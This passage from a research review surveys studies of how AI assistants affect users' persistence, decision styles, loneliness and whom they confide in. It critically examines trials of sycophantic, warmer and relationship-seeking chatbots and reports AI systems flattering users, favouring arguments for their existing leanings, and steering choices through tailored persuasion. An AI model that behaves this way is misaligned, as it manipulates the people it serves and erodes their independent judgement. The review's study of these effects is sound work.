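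It also doesn't show what happens when the support stops, because students still had the app when they answered the last questionnaire. In von Boros and colleagues' trial, people who did the exercises improved on the stress-adjusted score, but three months after the course the improvement had shrunk and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Across everyone assigned to the course, the estimated change on the five-point Brief Resilience Scale was 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.13, partly because almost a third of them never opened the course. Still, if six weeks of deliberate training changes scores so little, a slight tilt in an assistant's replies probably won't change them quickly either, unless resilience is much easier to lose than to build.

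### Giving up sooner after AI help

The best experimental evidence that AI can reduce persistence comes from a study in which it provided answers rather than comfort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published in April 2026, Grace Liu and colleagues paid people in the United States to work through short sets of problems online. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked without AI throughout. The assistant was preloaded with each problem, and in the fraction tasks with the solution too, so participants could just type "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone.

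Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
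| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But participants with GPT-5 could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The analysis left out 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group.

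In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those problems, then removed it, in case the change of screen was distracting. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The three-point gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance (*d* = 0.10, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.26). This experiment was the largest of the three, and it leaves open whether AI help reduced persistence with fractions at all.

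The average may hide differences between people who used the AI in different ways. Of the participants given AI access in the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or explanations, and 12% had not used it. Those who asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group, so the losses were concentrated among people who had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers.

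However, people chose how to use the AI, so getting answers from it may not have caused the losses. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had worked with AI. The most likely explanation is that the more able or motivated participants chose not to use it. Similarly, people who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on the easy problems beforehand, but three easy problems are only a rough measure of motivation.

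The third experiment is better evidence of an effect on persistence. Participants read pairs of short texts and answered questions about them, and the researchers also counted an answer as skipped if it came within five seconds, too soon to have read the texts. The difference remained after they removed the two lowest-scoring people from the AI group. However, an 8% skip rate among 85 people with three questions each is only about 20 skipped questions.

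These experiments show that a short period of easy answers can leave people less successful, and perhaps less persistent, immediately afterwards. Showing a lasting loss of resilience would need more evidence. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, within minutes of removing the AI, and point out that the effect might have disappeared a few hours later.

The test problems also closely resembled the earlier ones, and in the fraction experiments one of the three test problems was an exact repeat. The control group had practised on such problems unaided, while many people in the AI group had not. Part of the gap in problems solved may therefore reflect missed practice, which the AI group could make up with another 15 minutes of work. Skipped problems also counted as unsolved, so the numbers of problems solved and skipped are not independent evidence.

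Skipping a fraction problem in a low-paid online task is also a mild form of giving up. There is no penalty for it, and people might do it because they are bored or annoyed at losing a useful tool. The effect would be evidence about resilience only if it extended to difficulties that people care about and had not discussed with the AI. For example, Ruth would have to give up sooner on a hard conversation because an assistant had been solving her statistics exercises.

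Liu and colleagues give two reasons to expect such effects to grow. They suggest that when an assistant finishes tasks in seconds, people adjust their sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels slower and asking for help again becomes more tempting. People who rarely work alone may also never discover what they are capable of, like an anxious child whose parents remove every difficulty. Both ideas are plausible, but a single 15-minute session cannot test either.

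## Changes in how people decide and whom they ask

Suppose that in January Ruth discussed the job advert with both her sister and the assistant. By June she discusses such things only with the assistant. She may be as tolerant of risk and as resilient as before, but the way she makes decisions has changed.

### Five decision styles

*Decision-Making Style* (Scott and Bruce, 1995) introduced a widely used questionnaire on decision style. People rate how much they agree with 25 statements, five for each of five styles. Scott and Bruce had planned to measure four styles and found the fifth, the spontaneous style, while developing their scales.

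| Style | Typical approach | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Search thoroughly and compare the options logically | "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way." |
| Intuitive | Rely on hunches and feelings | "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition." |
| Dependent | Look for advice and direction from others | "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people." |
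| Avoidant | Postpone or avoid deciding | "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on." |
| Spontaneous | Get the decision over with quickly | "I generally make snap decisions." |

*Decision-making styles in the context of colorectal cancer screening* explains that the styles are independent. The same person can score high on several, and may favour one in a particular kind of situation.

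If the steering argument is right, comfort nudges should raise Ruth's avoidant score, since each one makes it easier to put off a decision. Consulting an assistant often might also raise her dependent score, but that would be less worrying. UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, a summary of research with the questionnaire, reports that people with a more avoidant style did worse on tests of decision-making competence (a correlation of −0.21) and had worse outcomes from their decisions (−0.29). The dependent style had no clear relationship with competence. These correlations are modest, and people may start avoiding decisions because earlier ones turned out badly.

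No trial appears to have given people this questionnaire before and after months of using an assistant. The available evidence is about how people use advice and whom they ask for it.

### Someone who always asks and always checks

Daniel, an invented colleague of Ruth's, consults an assistant before every choice, from lunch to his pension. He also asks it for the best objections to its own advice, checks its facts and often decides against it. Few people consult one that often, but in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 19% did so about daily or more often.

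Daniel would probably score high on both the dependent and the rational style. That combination may be harmless. UBC Sauder describes a study of pharmaceutical professionals who had recently changed roles. Those with a dependent style tended to fit their jobs less well, unless they also relied heavily on a rational style.

Daniel's questionnaire score could also be misleading, because the sample statement for the dependent style mentions "other people". If he used to consult his wife and now consults an assistant, he might agree less with that statement, and his dependent score would fall even though he relies on advice as much as ever.

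The number of conversations someone has with an AI assistant is not enough to identify their decision style. In a preliminary study for *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), people with a more rational style used a conversational decision aid slightly more, and so did people with a more avoidant style. Both correlations were about 0.2. Thorough people may ask many questions to compare the options, while avoidant people may do so to delay choosing.

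In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the person's leaning.

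Even so, the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together. They also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the AI to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the findings to the AI supplying enough useful information to outweigh its flattery.

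Participants who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leanings more than the others did. This is mildly reassuring about Daniel, since it doesn't suggest that regular users stop considering the other side. But the participants had chosen how much to use AI, and the tasks were unlike deciding whether to confront a friend.

Careful users can still be open to an AI's influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three shares with similar prospects, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When it tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59% of participants reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not.

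Tailoring made people feel more influenced, but it did not detectably change how correct or trustworthy they thought the AI was. Daniel could therefore remain sceptical of his assistant and still move toward its recommendations, especially if it knows a lot about him. He would have lost nothing by doing so in this experiment, because several rankings were defensible. But an assistant that consistently moves him toward some defensible options over others, across many decisions, is steering him.

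Daniel's careful checking also doesn't show whether he could decide without the assistant. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74 people) agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Some described handing over decisions, including ones about work, health and where to eat, and one felt a need to talk to a chatbot before deciding.

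Those 74 people typically used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, but their sessions were about as long as other users'. On average, they disagreed with the statements in existing scales of AI dependence, such as that they could not bear to lose access. Scales that measure distress may therefore miss someone like Daniel, who would not be upset to lose his assistant but might take much longer to choose a pension without it.

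These accounts cannot show that chatbots made anyone less decisive, because someone who asks a chatbot about every restaurant may have asked friends just as often before. Taking the assistant away for a while would be a better test, and the section "What studies of chatbot users over weeks and months have found" covers people who felt more autonomous after such a break.

### Asking an assistant instead of a friend

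People may ask an AI for different things than they would ask a person. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people with an AI adviser asked more factual and ethical questions than people with a human one, and more often asked directly for advice. They also rated the AI as far more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92). The human advisers were strangers, however, so these differences may not hold for Ruth, who would otherwise ask her sister.

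Ibrahim and colleagues compared AI with close friends and family in five studies. The first, with 228 people, asked which kinds of support mattered to them when they discussed a personal situation. People cared much more about receiving understanding and care from someone close than from an AI (*d* = 0.77), and more about having their strengths recognised (*d* = 0.64). The source made no clear difference to how much they cared about practical advice.

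The second study found that a sycophantic AI gave people more of what they mainly wanted from friends. After discussing a real situation, the 391 participants rated it higher than a neutral AI for understanding and care (*d* = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (*d* = 0.73), but not for practical advice. In the third study, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26).

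This suggests one way Ruth might have stopped confiding in her sister. After each conversation with the assistant, she may feel that there is nothing left to discuss, even if she never decided that it gives better advice than her sister.

The fourth study was the three-week trial described in the first section. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations. They chose from topics that involved something possibly unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

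| Outcome in the sycophantic group | Difference (*d*) | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller preference for close people over the AI as advisers | 0.19 | Yes |
| Lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 | Yes |
| Less feeling of being understood by other people | 0.08 | No |
| Less time spent with others | 0.03 | No |
| More intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) | 0.01 | No |

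People in the sycophantic group enjoyed their social lives slightly less, perhaps because of the comparison with the AI, but they did not withdraw from their friends or become noticeably surer of themselves. On average, people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues link the lower satisfaction to this narrower gap, though they did not randomise how understood people felt.

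The two AIs probably differed more than most commercial products do. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, and they used a second step to strip affirming language from the neutral AI's replies. But neither AI remembered earlier conversations, and an assistant that did might have had a stronger effect.

The third premise is that influence lasts and builds up between conversations. The shift toward the AI appeared early and then held for the rest of the three weeks. If each conversation had added the same amount and nothing had faded, the difference after one week would have been a third of the difference after three. If a fifth of the accumulated effect had faded between conversations, the one-week difference would have been nearly two-thirds of the three-week difference. The observed pattern fits fast fading better than slow accumulation, so another six months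 of similar conversations might add very little. However, with an effect this small, the weekly figures are too imprecise to rule out slow growth.

There may also have been no cumulative effect. Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek advice from the particular AI they had been using. Someone who liked it on the first day could give the same answer then and two weeks later. That answer would be an opinion about a product, which could change as soon as the product did. To find a change in decision style, the researchers would have had to ask participants, some weeks after the trial, whom they had turned to with their latest problem.

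People felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. Their mood after conversations and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. If people become attached to an assistant gradually, a three-week trial might be too short to detect its effect on whom they ask for advice.

Users may also seek out sycophantic AI. In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without being told which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful.

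Conlon and Schwardmann seemed to find the opposite. Their participants rated an extra-sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. But the ordinary version already flattered people about as much as the average commercial model does, so users may want more affirmation than a strictly neutral AI gives and still dislike an AI that overdoes it. The tasks also differed, and people probably want sympathy more about a friendship than about an investment.

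### Support from a source people did not choose

Many people first receive emotional support from an assistant while using it for something else. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (August 2026) tested whether support people hadn't chosen affects their later preferences. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. The combined analysis covered 944 people.

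Participants who had asked for an AI and got one rated their conversations highest. Those who had wanted a person but got an AI mostly rated the experience no better than people who had talked with a person. Yet being assigned an AI made people more likely to want one in future, with 70.1% saying they would choose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The difference also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human.

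After five minutes with an AI, the share of people who wanted an AI rose by only about two points, from about 68%. In the group that talked with a person, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the difference between the groups therefore seems to come from people who moved toward human company after trying it. They also found their human partners much less judgemental than they had expected. Because every group had a conversation, the experiments can't precisely separate the effect of talking with an AI from that of talking with a person. But they suggest that one conversation with a sympathetic stranger can change people's preferences at least as much as one with an AI.

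The same research also uses the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which gives better evidence of a shift toward AI. Its 981 participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about assigned personal topics, assigned non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the beginning and end, they were asked separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues, so they could choose both.

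| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI: start | End | Would choose a human: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Personal conversations changed whom people wanted to confide in, but daily AI use alone evidently did not, since preferences hardly moved in the non-personal group. In the group that chose its own topics, which is closest to ordinary use, preference for AI rose almost as much as in the personal group, but the decline in preference for humans was not clearly different from that in the non-personal group.

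The trial found no clear differences in loneliness between these groups, so people may come to see an AI as another reasonable confidant without becoming lonelier, at least within a month. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis left out many who dropped out, missed daily sessions or used the chatbot little, so the results describe those who kept using it.

The study also cannot show whether the shift was cumulative. It measured preferences only on the first and last days, so the whole change might have come from the first few conversations. It did not record whom people later confided in, and someone who said they would discuss personal matters with an AI might still have turned to a relative.

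### Looking for lost autonomy in real conversations

Experiments can miss rare but serious cases, which are easier to find in a large number of real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers used Claude to classify about 1.5 million conversations people had with it during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm.

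The table gives Anthropic's reported frequencies of severe potential for harm and how often the researchers found signs in the conversation that the harm had happened.

| Category | What it means | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user may come to believe something false | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user may adopt the assistant's moral verdict in place of her own | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
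| Action distortion | The user may hand over decisions or actions that should express her values | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so its figures can match or exceed those for severe potential. Mild potential was far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each category. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

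Action distortion comes closest to a change in decision style. Typically, a user asks what to say to a partner or employer, accepts the assistant's wording unchanged and comes back for the next instruction. Some users sent such messages to partners or relatives, then returned to the conversation and expressed regret. The researchers give "it wasn't me" as an example of what these users said.

Ruth sent a message that left out her grievance, so something similar may have happened to her on a smaller scale. But Daniel would not count as disempowered just because he asks about everything. The researchers treat deference as harmless unless it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's values. They likewise exclude lost skills, unless people need those skills to see the world accurately or act on their values.

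The lack of confirmed cases of value distortion is weak evidence that it does not happen, because the method could detect it only if a user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted would have no reason to complain, since the assistant's judgement would now seem right to her. Even among users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, most still expressed belief rather than regret.

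Slow changes are even harder to detect, because the researchers analysed each conversation separately. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant about two of her 20 decisions in January and 12 of 20 in June. Even a flawless classifier might find nothing wrong with any of those 14 conversations, because the change is in how often she asks, which nobody can see from one conversation.

The researchers looked for a trend over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. But the researchers did not follow the same people, so the increase could mean that users were changing, that they had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or that different people were submitting ratings.

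Linking one person's conversations over many months would show whether she asked more often, about smaller matters, or with less thought of her own. It would miss the decisions she never mentioned to the assistant. If the fourth premise is true, Ruth's new hesitancy should also show up in those decisions.

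## What studies of chatbot users over weeks and months have found

To learn whether Ruth had become more hesitant, a researcher would have to test her more than once and compare her with similar people who used an assistant less. Several teams have followed chatbot users for two weeks to a year. Most wanted to know whether chatbots make people lonelier, so they measured loneliness, mood, well-being and attachment to the chatbot. None of the teams reports measuring risk tolerance or decision style.

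Two trials measured resilience. It rose slightly in the six-week trial of Flourish. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes the other trial, which followed people up after one, three and five months. Those who had used the companion app Replika became more resilient and less lonely. But the comparison group also had different support from teachers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Replika.

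The rest of the evidence is indirect, but it can still show whether repeated conversations have lasting effects and how fast those effects grow. Loneliness is a reasonable outcome to examine first, because daily conversations with a chatbot should affect it sooner than they affect risk tolerance. If a month of daily conversations hardly changes loneliness, a large change in risk tolerance would be surprising.

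### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, exposed people to different levels of "relationship-seeking" in AI. This trait covers humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of wanting to get closer to the user.

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers took pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one formal. From these they worked out a fixed list of numbers, v, that makes the first kind of reply more likely when it is added to the activations. During a conversation, each activation a in one layer of the model becomes

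a + λ · v

where λ is the dose. At zero the model behaves normally, at +1 it is very warm and at −1 very cold. The name "steering vector" refers to steering the model, not the user.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can override them by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this, the warmth scores of instructed models changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model.

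Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses. Participants talked with the chatbot, a version of Llama, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the subject (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished the month, and dropout did not differ between the versions. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

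People gradually tired of the warmth. In the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. People found the two about equally helpful throughout. The lift in mood after talking with a warm version also shrank over the month. A developer who tunes a model on reactions to single conversations will overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth a few weeks later.

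Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants reported how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so part of it may have been a reaction to parting. At the end, 44% of participants said an optional goodbye. Participants' odds of doing so were twice those of people who had only one session.

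The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider a possible early sign of dependence. About one more person in every 23 fell into this group when the chatbot was warm rather than cold.

Warmth made no detectable difference to psychological health. The gap between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and 0.04 SD for social health, with a margin of 0.06. These estimates are precise enough to rule out even a modest effect of warmth over a month. They are also some evidence about sycophancy, because the steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. But everyone in this comparison had a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of a month of daily conversation itself.

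Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because very emotional replies put people off. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28. Models released through 2025 were therefore moving toward the dose with the largest effect, though newer ones may not have continued the trend.

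### One session compared with a month

A cumulative effect is, by definition, larger than the change a single exposure leaves, and Kirk and colleagues provide a rough test for one. After a month of conversations, people who used warm versions of a chatbot were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who used cold ones. Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

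Beliefs about whether AI systems are really conscious followed the same pattern, with differences of 4.9 points after a month of conversations and 0.9 points after a single session. The questions were about AI in general, so talking with one chatbot had affected participants' beliefs about other AI systems too. This is a small example of what the fourth premise requires.

The comparison is flawed, though, because people in the month-long study answered on the day of their last conversation, while the others answered a month after their only session. A single session might have had much the same effect on the day, and that effect might then have faded. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to question the first group again after a month without the chatbot. They also did not assign people to the two studies at random.

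One of their measures, reliance on the AI, is close to decision style. Each week, participants said whether they wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. People who talked about personal matters scored 7.2 points higher than people who talked about policy in the first week, and 10.1 points higher by the fourth.

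Advice about one's own life is easier to act on than arguments about UK policy. That could explain the gap in the first week, but it less obviously explains why the gap grew. If the gap kept growing by about a point a week, it would reach about 31 points after six months, but it might equally have levelled off in the fifth week. For comparison, people who used warm versions saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points. That view seems to have formed within a week and then stayed the same.

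### Comparing chatbots with other ways to spend the time

In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). Compared with the control group, the chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants in total and that those in the chatbot group spent less time with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

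Before the study, the researchers wrote in their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that the conversations might help people reflect and cope, or might encourage rumination (dwelling on problems without resolving them). They also wrote that chatbots might strengthen people's social lives or replace part of them. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in both cases.

The effects may still be small. The study plan called for a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person only from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 52nd. Louis Fréget told Fortune that a conversation might in some cases leave someone "slightly less inclined to go out".

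It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. People who have to think about their worries every day may ruminate whether they type to a chatbot or write in a diary. Participants chose their own tools and reported how many days they used them, and the researchers never saw the conversations. This makes the trial realistic, but nobody can check whether sycophantic replies did more harm than neutral ones.

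*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports a smaller trial that did include a diary, with 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, each student texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another student or kept a brief diary. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, only those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept a diary.

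Talking with Sam improved students' mood immediately afterwards, about as much as texting a person did, but these daily improvements did not add up to less loneliness. In the simple model of accumulation, this corresponds to a decay rate close to 100%. If an assistant's reassurance works the same way, Ruth could feel calmer after every reply and still be unchanged in June.

The same distinction helps explain the most favourable research on companion apps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2024) reports that people felt less lonely after using such an app, in measurements taken over a week. Someone can feel less lonely after each conversation without being less lonely in general, so these findings are compatible with the students' results.

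UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) also reports that students who had texted each other were the most likely to continue after the study, even though the chatbot, Sam, had expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students more often returned empathy when their partner was a person, and the researchers suspect that giving support, as well as receiving it, eases loneliness.

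In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk with the chatbot Replika or play word games, which involved no conversation, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness or social health (how people felt about their relationships and their place in a community).

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, and those who most wanted company at the start tended to see it as more humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano think this is how chatbots affect people's social lives. But they did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, and their main measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike. People who tend to give extreme answers could also score high on both humanlikeness and relationship effects even if the two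 were unrelated.

### Taking the assistant away

Most trials so far gave people a chatbot to talk to. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up a technology for a set period. The researchers recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

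These users resemble Ruth more closely than daily users of companion apps do. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the long-break group than in the short-break group. The long-break group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and the gap in time spent socialising widened as the break went on. Their working hours did not clearly change. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and about 42% described little or no change.

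In about 8% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If Ruth stopped asking her sister for advice because the assistant was easier to reach, a two-week break might be enough to get her asking again.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was still 0.16 SD, although people were free to use AI again. In the simple model, a difference between two groups shrinks by the decay rate with each new conversation. After 14 daily conversations, about 4% of the difference would be left at a decay rate of 20%, 49% at 5% and 87% at 1%. The result therefore fits slow decay better than fast decay.

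A lasting difference could have other explanations. People may have revived friendships during the break, and those could last however they used ChatGPT afterwards. They may also have continued to use AI less. They said they did, but the usage data that 326 participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups.

Two further differences appeared only at the follow-up. People who had taken the long break felt more competent (capable of doing things well) and more autonomous (free to act by their own choice). Each difference was 0.18 SD, enough to move an average person to about the 57th percentile. By contrast, the daily users in the ethnographic study described at the start said chatbots had increased their agency.

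If assistants had been slowly weakening these feelings, a break should restore them, though recovery might take more than two weeks. Still, it is odd that the gains appeared only once people could use their assistants again. Perhaps managing without AI for two weeks gave them a sense of achievement, as finishing any challenge might. The evidence on autonomy is also borderline after allowing for the number of outcomes tested. And feeling autonomous is different from having an independent decision style, since Daniel, who asks an assistant about everything, may still feel entirely free.

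The break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. This would be expected if an assistant's influence builds up over months or years, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that long-standing users have worked AI more deeply into their routines. But total exposure also depends on daily use, and the effect was no larger among people who spent more time with AI each day. Early adopters' work or social lives may also differ from those of later users in ways that make a break affect them more.

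Dropout could also have biased the result. About 26% of the short-break group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the long-break group, perhaps because the long break earned an $80 bonus and the short one $5.71. This could create a false effect if the people who stayed only for the larger bonus were becoming less lonely anyway. But they would make up only about a seventh of those who finished the long break, so their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than everyone else's to explain the whole difference, which is unlikely.

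Participants also knew how long their break was, and many people expect time away from a screen to do them good. If this expectation had simply made their answers rosier, their mood and general well-being would probably have improved, but neither clearly did. The experiment also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, so it provides little evidence about the users most attached to it.

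### Surveys lasting a year

Apart from the two trials that measured resilience, the chatbot experiments described so far lasted about a month at most. Surveys have covered longer periods, but their participants chose how much to use chatbots. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long survey mentioned in the first section, Folk and Dunn questioned people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

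Increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness on their single question about isolation, but no clear loss on their broader measure of social connection, which was also more stable over time. Chatbot use may therefore affect a passing feeling without changing the underlying tendency. If the same is true of hesitancy, Ruth might be more hesitant for a month without becoming a more hesitant person.

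Alternatively, a year may have been too short to show an effect that had already begun, because a stable measure changes slowly. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart. Among the 331 people who answered both surveys and still used chatbots, the number who described companionship as part of their relationship with the chatbots rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at first later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. This resembles the feedback loop in which a small initial leaning grows, though another 108 people had stopped using chatbots altogether.

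The links with well-being were very weak. People whose initial use was one standard deviation (SD) more intense had well-being about 0.03 SD lower a year later, through their continued use. A difference of that size would put an average person at the 49th percentile. Even if chatbots caused all of it, it would be hard to notice in anyone's life. Initial use had no other clear link with later well-being.

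The loss of nearly two-thirds of the sample is less damaging than it looks, because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, and could not be reached. Of the 480 or so who remained, over 90% took part again. But intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences statistically, which works only for differences they had measured or modelled correctly.

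### Why the results disagree

The table lists the studies roughly in order of how firmly they show cause, strongest first. Fang and colleagues appear twice because they randomised the type of chatbot but let people choose how much to use it.

| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmer or colder chatbot | Appeal, attachment, psychological health | Appeal of warmth fell, attachment rose, no effect on health |
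| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Life as usual | Loneliness, life satisfaction, mood, meals alone | All worse with daily AI conversations |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 296 | 2 weeks | Another student or a journal | Loneliness | Fell only with another student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Word games | Loneliness, social health | No clear difference |
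| Fang and colleagues, type of chatbot | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, kind of conversation | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | No clear difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks' follow-up | One-day break from AI | Loneliness, social contact, well-being | Less lonely and more social after a long break |
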